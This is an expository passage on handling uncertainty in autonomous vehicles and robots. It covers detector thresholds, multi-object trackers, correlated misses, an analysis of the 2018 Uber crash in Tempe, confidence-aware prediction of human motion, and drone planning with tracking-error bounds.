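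On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds missed between 18.8 and 19.4 percent of objects in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98 percent of 200 random splits. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the share of missed objects back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

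This method sets the level of misses and accepts however many false alarms result, so Taylor and colleagues propose setting the trade-off between the two instead. The user chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the system keeps a box if its probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. This is the cost rule from above with $\lambda = C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{false}}$. To estimate the probability, they trained a model of many small decision trees on 21,831 BDD100K images. Its inputs include the box's score, size and position, its overlap with higher-scoring boxes, and values from inside the detector.

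With a fixed exchange rate between misses and false alarms, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no gain. Their weighted total of misses and false alarms was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold for all conditions. This is probably because a limit on misses forces the threshold down at night however many false alarms result, while under a fixed exchange rate the threshold is lowered only until detecting one more object would add too many false alarms. Whether weather-adaptive thresholds are worthwhile therefore depends on whether the engineer wants to limit misses or the weighted total. Neither approach accounts for driving more slowly in fog, which would make each miss less dangerous.

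The estimated probabilities had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points on BDD100K validation images. Surplus boxes with probabilities near zero may account for much of this low error, since the detector produced about 153 boxes per training image. In DAWN's fog images, the probabilities were too low near the 9.1 percent cut-off for $\lambda = 10$, where 17 percent of boxes were real. Discarding such a box has an expected loss of 1.7 false alarms, compared with 0.83 for keeping it, so the rule discards boxes that it should keep.

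The study has other limits. The car must identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. The guarantee assumes exchangeable images within each condition and sets no separate limit for missed pedestrians. The detector missed 11 to 18 percent of the objects even when it kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, and no threshold can recover those. Taylor and colleagues have reported only parts of their evaluation of the new rule, and they still plan to develop a guarantee on its misses.

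### How trackers build confidence over several frames

A planner seldom acts on a single frame. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each known object's box will be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the detected box. The tracker matches predicted and detected boxes by IoU, often combined with appearance.

*Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that trackers use to separate real objects from false detections. A new track stays unconfirmed until it has lasted a minimum number of frames. Many trackers require a higher score to start a track than to continue one, and they delete a track after it has gone undetected for too long. These rules reduce false alarms but add delay. If a tracker needs three frames and receives ten per second, it confirms a pedestrian 0.2 seconds after first detecting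 her. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

Low scores are especially common when one object partly hides another. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows a person whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as somebody else blocks the view. A tracker that discards boxes below 0.5 loses this person in the second frame. ByteTrack keeps the low-scoring boxes. It first matches boxes that score above a threshold, by default 0.6, to existing tracks, then compares the remaining tracks with the low-scoring boxes. This second step uses only overlap, because appearance is unreliable when an object is blurred or hidden. A low-scoring box that matches a track continues it, and the tracker discards the other low-scoring boxes as background. It keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames in case the object reappears.

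On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with SORT, a simple tracker that uses only high-scoring boxes. The method reduced the number of times a track switched to another person from 291 to 159. It also raised tracking accuracy, which counts missed boxes, false boxes and identity switches as errors, from 74.6 to 76.6 percent.

The results on BDD100K driving videos are harder to interpret. Accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 30.9 to 39.4 percent, but identity switches increased from 10,067 to 27,902. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the Kalman filter for these videos because it failed with large camera movements and a low frame rate. Part of the gain may come from that change. Also comparing appearance in the first matching step raised accuracy to 45.5 percent and reduced identity switches to 9,140.

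ByteTrack can keep following a pedestrian it already tracks, but it starts new tracks only from high-scoring boxes. A child who steps out between parked cars and scores 0.4 in every frame therefore never gets a track. If 0.4 were anywhere near the true probability, the cost rule with a threshold of 0.01 would have the car brake at once. Tracking benchmarks penalise this failure only lightly, since the accuracy measure counts a missed box and a false box equally.

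### What the confidence of a track refers to

Some trackers assign a confidence to the whole track, most commonly the average of its detection scores, according to *Minkowski Tracker* (2022). For the partly hidden person this average would be 0.43, which is not the probability that the person exists, because people still exist when they are hidden from view. The average also doesn't account for the chance that the tracker has joined boxes from two different people, so *Minkowski Tracker* combines each score with the estimated probability of the match. *A two-stage data association approach for 3D Multi-object Tracking* (2021) instead computes confidence from how well the detections fit the track and how long the object has gone undetected.

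Other trackers use the score inside the calculation. In *SCTracker* (2023), it determines how strongly a detected box corrects the Kalman filter's prediction. The filter's measurement noise $R$, which describes how inaccurate the detected position may be, becomes

$$R_c = R\,(1 - \text{score}^2).$$

A score of 0.9 reduces the noise to 0.19 of its normal value, while a score of 0.4 leaves it at 0.84. This treats a class score as a measure of position accuracy, so a clearly visible pedestrian with a badly placed box would pull the track off course. *BoostTrack++* (2024) instead uses the track to adjust the score, raising it if the detection's box overlaps a predicted track. The raised score also depends on earlier images, so a later component that combined it with the track's history would count the same evidence twice.

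### Five misses with one cause

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in five frames in a row is $0.2^5$, or 0.032 percent. If instead one cause, such as glare from a low sun, affects all five frames equally, the detector misses her either in all of them or in none, and the probability is close to 20 percent.

Reality is likely to lie between these extremes, but a small shared cause is enough to dominate. Suppose glare blinds the detector completely during 5 percent of approaches, and that in the others it misses 15.8 percent of frames independently. The overall miss rate is still 20 percent per frame. The probability of five misses in a row is now

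$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.158^5 \approx 0.050,$$

which is more than 150 times the figure for independent frames. Nearly all of it comes from the glare, so adding more frames would hardly reduce it.

On the road, consecutive misses often share a cause. Five frames at 30 frames per second cover a sixth of a second, while glare or a parked van can impair detection for the whole approach. Taylor and colleagues note that weather persists for minutes. Engineers can avoid assuming that misses are independent by counting how many approaches in recorded drives contain five consecutive misses.

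Repeated detections raise the same problem. Suppose the prior probability that a person is at some spot is 1 percent, and the detector marks a person in 80 percent of frames when one is there and in 5 percent when nobody is. Each detection multiplies the odds by 16, so one detection raises the probability to 14 percent, and three independent detections raise it to 98 percent. But if the cause is a life-size poster on a bus shelter, the second and third detections are almost certain after the first. They add almost no information, so the probability should stay near 14 percent.

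### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with a human operator on board to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the system recorded before impact.

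| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
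| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected her when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. A lower detection threshold would have made no difference after that, because the failure was in how the system used the detections.

The system predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and from the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. It treated an object of class "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was moving across the road. Even with the correct label, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed only if it had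 continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in its lane, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator during this delay. When the delay ended at 0.2 seconds, the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually instead of braking hard. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV struck the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

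Because the system had lost the track history, its decision came too late for ordinary braking, and the one-second delay then added to the lateness. The system could increase its deceleration by at most 5 m/s² per second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s², so it would have needed another 1.4 seconds just to reach full braking.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. To avoid possible radar interference, Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which did not depend on Uber's classifications.

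After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, later software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

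### Uncertainty estimates in safety engineering

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (DATE 2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht object that researchers often call uncertainty estimates essential for safety without explaining the connection. Safety is a property of the whole car, and an uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if something reacts to it. They think the closest parallel is the mechanisms that detect hardware faults while a system is running. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car", and then need a way to detect each fault and a reaction that keeps it from causing harm.

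Aravantinos and Schlicht doubt that anyone can verify a network's uncertainty value, because images come without a true uncertainty to compare it with. Running several networks or dropout passes doesn't solve this, since all the sampled answers come from the networks under test. They recommend using the continuous value only to detect faults, which are either present or absent, and measuring diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that a mechanism detects. This concept comes from the car safety standard ISO 26262. If a threshold on uncertainty flags 70 of a detector's 100 dangerous errors on a test set, its coverage is 70 percent.

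Their criticism is fair, and coverage is a useful test, but it isn't enough for a driving system. A monitor that always raises an alarm has 100 percent coverage, so engineers must also count false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. They must also check that alarms come early enough for the car to act on them.

A probability estimate can change a car's action early enough to prevent a collision. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, so it needs 21 metres to stop. At 40 metres, it estimates a probability of 0.005 that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van. This is below the 0.01 threshold for a hard stop but above the 0.001 threshold for gentle slowing. If the car slows at 2.5 m/s², it is travelling at 30 km/h when the pedestrian comes into full view at 15 metres, and it can stop within 9 metres. If it ignored the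 estimate and braked only then, it would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h.

The example also shows why the continuous value is useful. A yes-or-no alarm set for hard stops would not have gone off at 0.005. Engineers could add a second alarm for gentle slowing, but the right threshold changes with speed, distance and traffic behind the car. A calibrated probability works with all of these thresholds, while an alarm needs a new test for each. Calibration allows engineers to check a group of values against outcomes, but it can't show that any single value is right.

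In Tempe, the uncertainty was visible even without a probability, because the labels kept changing for about four seconds while the object was in or near the road. A planner that slowed for any object whose label kept changing would have had time to act. This is a judgement in hindsight, and such a rule would also make the car slow unnecessarily elsewhere.

A second sensor can help with objects that never receive a box, but Aravantinos and Schlicht note that redundancy lowers failure rates only "on condition of independence". A camera and a lidar that both perform badly in dense fog would fail together, as consecutive frames would.

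The Tempe crash also doesn't fit the model of a component failure, since the driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards of this kind, in which a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

Measuring coverage is also useful for end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Such a model may not output boxes, so there may be no detection score to compare with a threshold. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that the relevant faults depend on the function a network performs, whatever method it uses. For an end-to-end model, a fault could be a planned path that passes within a metre of a pedestrian, and engineers could test how many such paths a monitor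 catches before the car has to brake.

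## Estimating confidence in a model of human motion

A detection score does not show where a pedestrian will go next. One well-established way to forecast motion is to assume that people walk towards goals. The robot predicts steps towards a likely goal, then uses the person's actual steps to judge how far it can trust the prediction.

### The noisily rational model

Let $Q(x, u; g)$ be the value of taking action $u$ at position $x$ for somebody who wants to reach goal $g$. The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, assumes that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$:

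$$P(u \mid x; \beta, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}$$

Fisac and colleagues define $Q$ as minus the sum of the step's length and the distance remaining to the goal after it. For a woman ten metres from her goal, a one-metre step straight ahead has a value of −10, and a one-metre step to either side about −11. A constant added to every $Q$ cancels out in the formula, so these values can be simplified to 0 and −1. If she has only these three actions, β determines her behaviour as follows.

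| β | Straight ahead | Each sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0 the goal has no influence and all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

The model comes from the mathematical psychology of choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's axiom that people choose among distinct options in proportion to how desirable each one is. The model is still common in robotics. For example, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses it to infer which object a user is steering a robot towards.

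### From the person's rationality to the model's fit

Engineers often set β to a constant in advance, as if it were a fixed trait of the person. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model, which changes how a robot should use it. The 2021 paper on *SHARP*, a later planning method, mentions both the older name, "rationality coefficient", and the newer one, "model confidence".

The model may fit a person's motion well while she crosses a room to a known door, but badly a minute later when she paces while on the phone. No constant value of β is right for both, so the robot has to keep estimating it as she moves.

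### Updating the belief in β

The robot keeps a belief $b(\beta)$, a probability for each candidate value of β. When it observes an action $u$, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the belief in each value by the probability that the model gives to the action under that value, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1:

$$b'(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta, g)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u \mid x; \hat\beta, g)\, b(\hat\beta)}$$

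The cameras record positions, so the robot infers the person's action from two successive positions. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten candidate values of β were enough, which keeps the update fast.

In the three-action example, let β be either 0 or 3, with a belief of 0.5 in each. The woman steps sideways. This had a probability of 0.045 under β = 3 and 0.333 under β = 0, so the new belief in β = 3 is

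$$\frac{0.045 \times 0.5}{0.045 \times 0.5 + 0.333 \times 0.5} \approx 0.12.$$

To forecast the next step, the robot averages the predictions of the two versions of the model, weighted by its belief in each. The probability of going straight is now 0.12 × 0.909 + 0.88 × 0.333, or about 0.40. A robot with β fixed at 3 would still forecast 0.91.

| Observed so far | Belief in β = 3 | Forecast probability of going straight |
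|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| One sideways step | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Two sideways steps | 0.02 | 0.34 |

With these values, the robot's confidence falls faster than it rises. A sideways step is 7.4 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 3, but a straight step is only 2.7 times as likely under β = 3 as under β = 0. It therefore takes two straight steps to restore the confidence lost after one sideways step.

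### Letting old evidence fade

Bayes' rule as written assumes that β never changes, so a long record of good predictions makes the robot slow to detect a change. After ten straight steps, the belief in β = 3 is 0.99996. If the woman then turns and walks sideways, the belief is still 0.51 after five more steps.

Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards an even spread between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write out a rule of this kind. Before each new observation, the robot mixes its latest belief with its initial one, $b^0$:

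$$b_{\text{before}}(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\, b_{\text{latest}}(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b^0(\beta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten straight steps raise the belief in β = 3 to only 0.97. The first sideways step cuts it to 0.62 and the second to 0.17. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the robot react faster but also discard good evidence sooner, so the forecast stays wider than necessary around a person who is walking predictably.

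### Inferring the goal as well

A sideways step may mean that the woman is going somewhere else. If the robot knows several possible goals, it can keep a joint belief $b(\beta, g)$ over all pairs of β and goal $g$, and update it with the same rule. In the running example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the person is shopping for groceries and the goals are the locations of items on the shelves.

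The next table extends the three-action example with a second goal, to the woman's left. For each goal, a step towards it has a value of 0 and the other two steps have a value of −1.

| Observed so far | Goal ahead, β = 3 | Goal to the left, β = 3 | β = 0, either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| A step to the left | 0.028 | 0.561 | 0.411 |
| A step to the left, then one to the right | 0.008 | 0.155 | 0.837 |

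With one goal, a step to the left cut the belief in β = 3 to 0.12. With two goals, the same step raises the belief to 0.59 because the step fits the second goal. The belief falls, to 0.16, only when she then steps to the right, which fits neither goal.

The table also shows why the robot should hold a joint belief about β and the goal. After the step to the left, the robot should give β = 3 a probability of 0.12 if the goal is ahead and 0.73 if the goal is to the left. Separate beliefs could not express this dependence, so Lu and colleagues keep the joint belief.

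The number of pairs grows quickly when the model has other unknowns. To avoid this, Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating the other quantities separately and updating β as if the current estimates were correct. Their drone estimates walking speed this way, using a running average of recent measurements.

Engineers can test goal probabilities against known outcomes, as they would test a detector's scores. The system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) infers which target a user is steering a cursor towards. It smooths the goal probabilities over time and recalibrates them with isotonic regression on a validation set. On 194 held-out trajectories, its accuracy was 74.6 percent after a quarter of the path, 91.2 percent after half and 98.7 percent after three quarters. These figures measure how early the system can identify the goal,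 but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

### Building an occupancy forecast

The robot builds an occupancy forecast one step at a time. It starts with all the probability at the person's current position. For each position she may have reached, it computes the probability of each action, works out where that action leads, and adds the probability to that place:

$$P(x_{\tau+1} \mid \beta, g) = \sum_{x_\tau} \sum_{u} \mathbb{1}\{x_{\tau+1} = f(x_\tau, u)\}\; P(u \mid x_\tau; \beta, g)\; P(x_\tau \mid \beta, g)$$

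Here $f$ is the motion model, which returns the next position, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the action leads to $x_{\tau+1}$ and 0 otherwise. The robot repeats this calculation for every future step and every pair of β and goal, then averages the results over the pairs, weighted by its belief in each.

The table gives the forecast for two steps ahead after the woman has taken one sideways step. The forecast assumes a single goal, far enough away that the values of the three actions stay the same.

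| Position after two more steps | β fixed at 3 | Belief updated to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 0.827 | 0.197 |
| One ahead and one to the left (same for right) | 0.082 | 0.206 |
| Two steps to the left (same for right) | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| Back at the same place | 0.004 | 0.196 |

If β were fixed at 3, a planner that accepts a collision risk of up to 1 percent could send a drone through the place two steps to her left. With the updated belief, the risk there is almost 10 percent.

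The robot has to multiply the step probabilities for each value of β before averaging over β. If it averaged at every step instead, the probability of two straight steps would be 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 rather than 0.197. The 0.16 is too low because a woman who has just gone straight is more likely to fit the model, and so to go straight again.

The amount of computation grows with the number of future steps, actions, goals and values of β. Lu and colleagues reduce it by simulating many random walkers in parallel on a graphics processor.

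### What β does not measure

The belief of 0.12 in β = 3 is a probability, unlike β itself, but only if β is either 0 or 3 and the rest of the model is right. If the woman's real goal is to the left and is missing from the robot's model, she will step left every time. The belief in β = 0 then approaches 1, so the robot correctly discounts its assumed goal, but it still gives a step to the left a probability of only one third. Engineers have to compare such forecasts with recorded walks to check their calibration.

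The size of β also depends on the units of $Q$. If the robot measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, every $Q$ becomes 100 times as large, and a β of 0.03 gives the same behaviour as a β of 3 did. Step length has a similar effect. With half-metre steps, the gap in value between going straight and going sideways falls from about 1 to about 0.5, so β must double to give the same probabilities. A threshold such as "slow down if β is below 1" is therefore meaningful only for the $Q$ it was tuned for.

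The choice of $Q$ also affects which unexpected behaviour lowers β. Under the formula of Fisac and colleagues, standing still has the same value as a step straight towards the goal, because the formula counts distance and not time. A pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road would therefore not lower the robot's confidence. The reward in *Legible Shared Autonomy* counts progress towards the goal and subtracts a weighted penalty for effort. If the weight on effort is low enough, stopping scores worse than walking on, so an unexpected stop lowers β.

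The forecast also depends on which actions the engineer lists, a weakness that Bobu, Scobee and colleagues studied. If there are two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the engineer adds two more routes that closely resemble the one on the right, all four get 0.25, so the probability of going left is halved although nothing about the person has changed. Even β = 0 therefore favours the side with more listed routes.

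An online study tested this by asking people to choose a path across a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent of participants went left. With two extra routes on the right, the standard noisily rational model predicted that 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent of a separate group did. The proposed model, LESS, reduces the weight of each route according to how many similar routes there are, and it predicted 47.5 percent. The difference from the standard model was statistically significant, although the second group had only 37 people, who chose between routes drawn on a screen rather than walking them.

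Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot. They argue that this is cautious, since a person who makes way reduces the danger. The argument holds for collisions, but the assumption may make the robot slow or cause it to get stuck. *AToM* (2025) simulated a person and a robot meeting at a doorway. One of the forecasts it tested treats people as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles. With this forecast, the robot tended to wait even when the person was waiting for it to go first. A robot that estimates β would have a related problem. When a person steps aside for it, she leaves the shortest path, so the robot's confidence in its model of her falls even though she is behaving sensibly.

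### When no hypothesis fits

A low β shows that something in the model is wrong, but not whether the problem is the goal, an obstacle missing from the map, or the assumption that the person prefers short paths. Inferring β jointly with the goal narrows this down. If β is low for one goal and high for another, the robot had assumed the wrong goal for the person. If β is low for every goal, none of the goals on the robot's list explains the person's motion.

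Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, made this distinction for robots that learn what people want from physical corrections. They observed that even robots that track their uncertainty estimate only which hypothesis is right, not whether any of them is. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the work to full demonstrations, using a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's hypotheses were different weightings of three aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop.

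When a person guided the arm close to the table, a little unsteadily, the robot found the right weighting with a fairly high β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, an aim the robot did not know. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β. A robot can therefore use the pattern of belief across hypotheses to tell a clumsy demonstration of a known aim from a skilful demonstration of an unknown one. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights to make β comparable between hypotheses, because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions. Values of β from different robots still can't be compared.

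Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot whose β is low under every hypothesis can stop and ask the person what she wants, or disregard the correction and carry on with its task. A car watching a pedestrian can't ask her what she wants, and disregarding her unexpected movement would mean keeping the forecast that has just failed, so the car has to widen the forecast.

They also point out that a person may want something missing from the robot's model while her behaviour still looks like a slightly noisy pursuit of something in it. Longer lists of hypotheses make this problem worse. If the robot in the example of the walking woman has a possible goal in each of the three directions, one of the goals explains her first step whatever it is, and the belief in β = 3 stays at exactly 0.5. A step to the left followed by one to the right lowers it to 0.20. With hundreds of destinations on its map,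 the robot may therefore need to observe many steps before it can detect that none of them is hers.

Using more than one β can also provide more information. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers what a demonstrator intends, uses one β for the choice of plan and another for how precisely the demonstrator carries it out. A pedestrian who walks steadily along a detour would have a low value for the first and a high value for the second. These values would not show the reason for the detour, but the robot could use them to forecast that she will continue along it.

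### Forecasts that rely less on exact probabilities

If the probabilities may be wrong, a robot can rely on them less. At the extreme, it ignores them and avoids every place the person could reach. Somebody who walks at 1 metre per second can be anywhere in a circle of 28 square metres after three seconds, which in most rooms leaves the robot nowhere to go.

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, propose a forecast between these extremes. At each step it keeps only the actions whose probability under the current belief is at least $\delta$, treats them as equally possible, and computes all the places they can lead to. It also computes how the robot's belief would change along each possible path, since that affects which actions it keeps later.

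An example with three actions shows the gain in robustness. With $\delta = 0.1$, the forecast for the next step includes all three actions for any belief in β = 3 between 0 and 0.81, so an error in the belief within that range does not change the forecast. With $\delta = 0.2$ and an even belief, the forecast excludes both sideways steps, which have a probability of 0.19 each. A careless choice of $\delta$ can therefore make the forecast as overconfident as the one it replaces.

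Bansal and colleagues tested a case in which the robot's model included two possible goals, but the person walked to a third, halfway between them. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the path straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The reachability-based forecast included that path, and the robot went around the person safely. But the Bayesian forecast inferred only the goal, so its confidence, β, could not fall. The result shows the danger of omitting the person's actual goal from the model, but it doesn't show that reachability works better than a forecast that adjusts its confidence.

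The forecast is guaranteed to contain every place the person can reach through actions that have a probability of at least $\delta$ under the true description of her, provided that each of those actions also has a probability of at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief. The robot can't check this condition while it is moving because it doesn't know the true description. The method also discards the probabilities of the places in the forecast, so a planner can no longer weigh a 0.1 percent risk against a 5 percent one.

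The same calculation can show how long a robot needs to regain confidence. In one example, the robot starts with a belief of 0.9 that a person is moving at random, when she is walking straight ahead. If she walks perfectly straight, the robot reaches a belief of 0.9 in the right model after 3.2 seconds. If she keeps to a 15-degree angle, which is still compatible with that model, it can take 11.2 seconds. Until then, Bansal and colleagues would have the robot plan for both possibilities.

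Nakamura and Bansal combine the two approaches for forecasts that give a mean and a spread for a driver's next actions. They divide the variance by β, which ranges from a chosen minimum to 1. Setting β to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged and setting it to 0.25 doubles the standard deviation, so the scale of β has a fixed meaning in this method. They then cut off the least likely actions and compute everywhere the car could go with the rest. In one test, a driver made a U-turn that the original forecast had not anticipated, and the method detected the possible collision 2 seconds earlier than the same forecast without β. The engineer still chooses the minimum β and the cut-off, and a driver whose actions fall outside the range they allow can leave the predicted area.

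## Planning robot motion from confidence-adjusted forecasts

When a person's motion stops matching the robot's model, the occupancy forecast widens and the planner has less free space. Fisac and colleagues built a planner for this situation and tested it on a small drone in a room 3.66 metres square with a person walking in it. The planner uses probabilities to account for uncertainty in the person's motion and a worst-case limit on how far the drone may stray from its planned path.

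### A worst-case limit on the drone's own error

To plan quickly, the planner treats the drone as a point that can change its velocity instantly. A real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and wind pushes it off course. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute in advance the farthest a drone can stray from its plan.

They describe the problem as a chase. The drone pursues the planned point, the planned point moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, and the wind blows in the worst direction. If $r$ is the state of the drone relative to the planned point and $l(r)$ is the distance between them, the value of the game is

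$$V(r) = \max_{\text{plan, wind}}\ \min_{\text{drone}}\ \max_{t}\ l(r_t).$$

This is the largest distance that would occur if the drone always responded as well as possible. The minimum of $V$ over all starting states is the tracking-error bound. A computer solves the game before the flight and stores the drone's best responses in a look-up table. In flight, the drone needs to use the table only near the edge of the bound. Elsewhere it can use any controller, such as one that saves energy.

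For a simulated quadrotor with a planned speed of up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and wind of up to 0.1 m/s, the bound was 0.81 metres in each direction. Real plans aren't designed to evade the drone, so the actual error is usually smaller. But a gust stronger than the engineers allowed for can push the drone outside the bound. The 2017 method also handled only stationary obstacles. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the method with three planners in a longer paper, also called *FaSTrack*.

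### Checking each point of a path

Fisac and colleagues extended the method to moving people. They count a collision if the drone enters a 0.3-metre square centred on the person, at any height. If the tracking-error bound is a box $E_x$ wide and $E_y$ deep, the drone could hit anyone whose position lies in a rectangle of $(0.3 + E_x)$ by $(0.3 + E_y)$ metres around the planned point. For each moment, the planner adds up the forecast probability inside this rectangle and rejects the point if the sum exceeds 1 percent.

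Suppose the box is 0.4 metres wide and deep, so the rectangle is a 0.7-metre square. If four grid cells in the square each have a probability of 0.3 percent, the sum is 1.2 percent and the planner rejects the point. With the simulated quadrotor's 0.81-metre bound, the square would be 1.92 metres wide, more than half the width of the room. A drone that flies inaccurately therefore needs a lot of clearance even when the forecast is good.

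The planner builds paths point by point, so rejecting one point also removes every path that would continue from it. The planner repeats the search as new forecasts arrive. A collision probability limit of zero would leave the drone almost nowhere to fly. Fisac and colleagues let the system's designers choose the limit and used 1 percent in their demonstration.

### Is the risk of a whole path below 1 percent?

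The designers want to limit the probability of a collision at any moment of the flight. The planner approximates it by the probability at the single most dangerous moment:

$$P(\text{collision at some moment}) \approx \max_{\tau} P(\text{collision at moment } \tau)$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound because the robot could also collide at moments other than the most dangerous one. A path with ten moments of 0.8 percent risk each passes the test, but if those risks were independent, the total risk would be $1 - 0.992^{10}$, or 7.7 percent.

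Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but they consider independence unrealistic because people move continuously, so someone who is clear of the drone now will probably still be clear of it a moment later. This is a good argument for a hovering drone, where the same few possible paths may account for the risk at all ten moments and the total may be close to 0.8 percent.

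It is weaker for a moving drone. Suppose the drone will fly past ten shelves along an aisle, and a woman has a 0.8 percent chance of stopping at each. She can stop at only one, so the risks add up to 8 percent, slightly more than if they were independent.

Adding the risks of all moments would give an upper bound on the path's risk, but the bound would depend on how finely the planner divides time. Checking twice as many moments would roughly double the sum without making the path more dangerous. A more exact check would run the forecast again along the chosen path, remove the probability that falls inside the rectangle at each step, and add up the amounts removed. This counts each possible walk only once. Checking every path in the search this way would take too long, but a planner might have time to check the final one.

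Fisac and colleagues' main defence is replanning. The drone can leave a path it once judged safe when the estimated risk rises. If the woman in the aisle slows down as she nears the third shelf, the forecast for that shelf rises above 1 percent and the drone takes another route.

Replanning fails if the warning comes too late. The person in the experiments walks at about 1 m/s, while the drone's planned speed is at most 0.25 m/s in each direction. The drone needs 1.4 seconds to move from the centre of the 0.7-metre square to its edge, and the person can walk 1.4 metres in that time. Climbing doesn't help, because a collision counts at any height. Replanning also fails if the drone is in a corner and every remaining path is too risky, since passing the test now doesn't ensure that a safe path will exist a second later. And it can't correct a forecast that stays wrong, for example when the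 person takes an action that the model leaves out.

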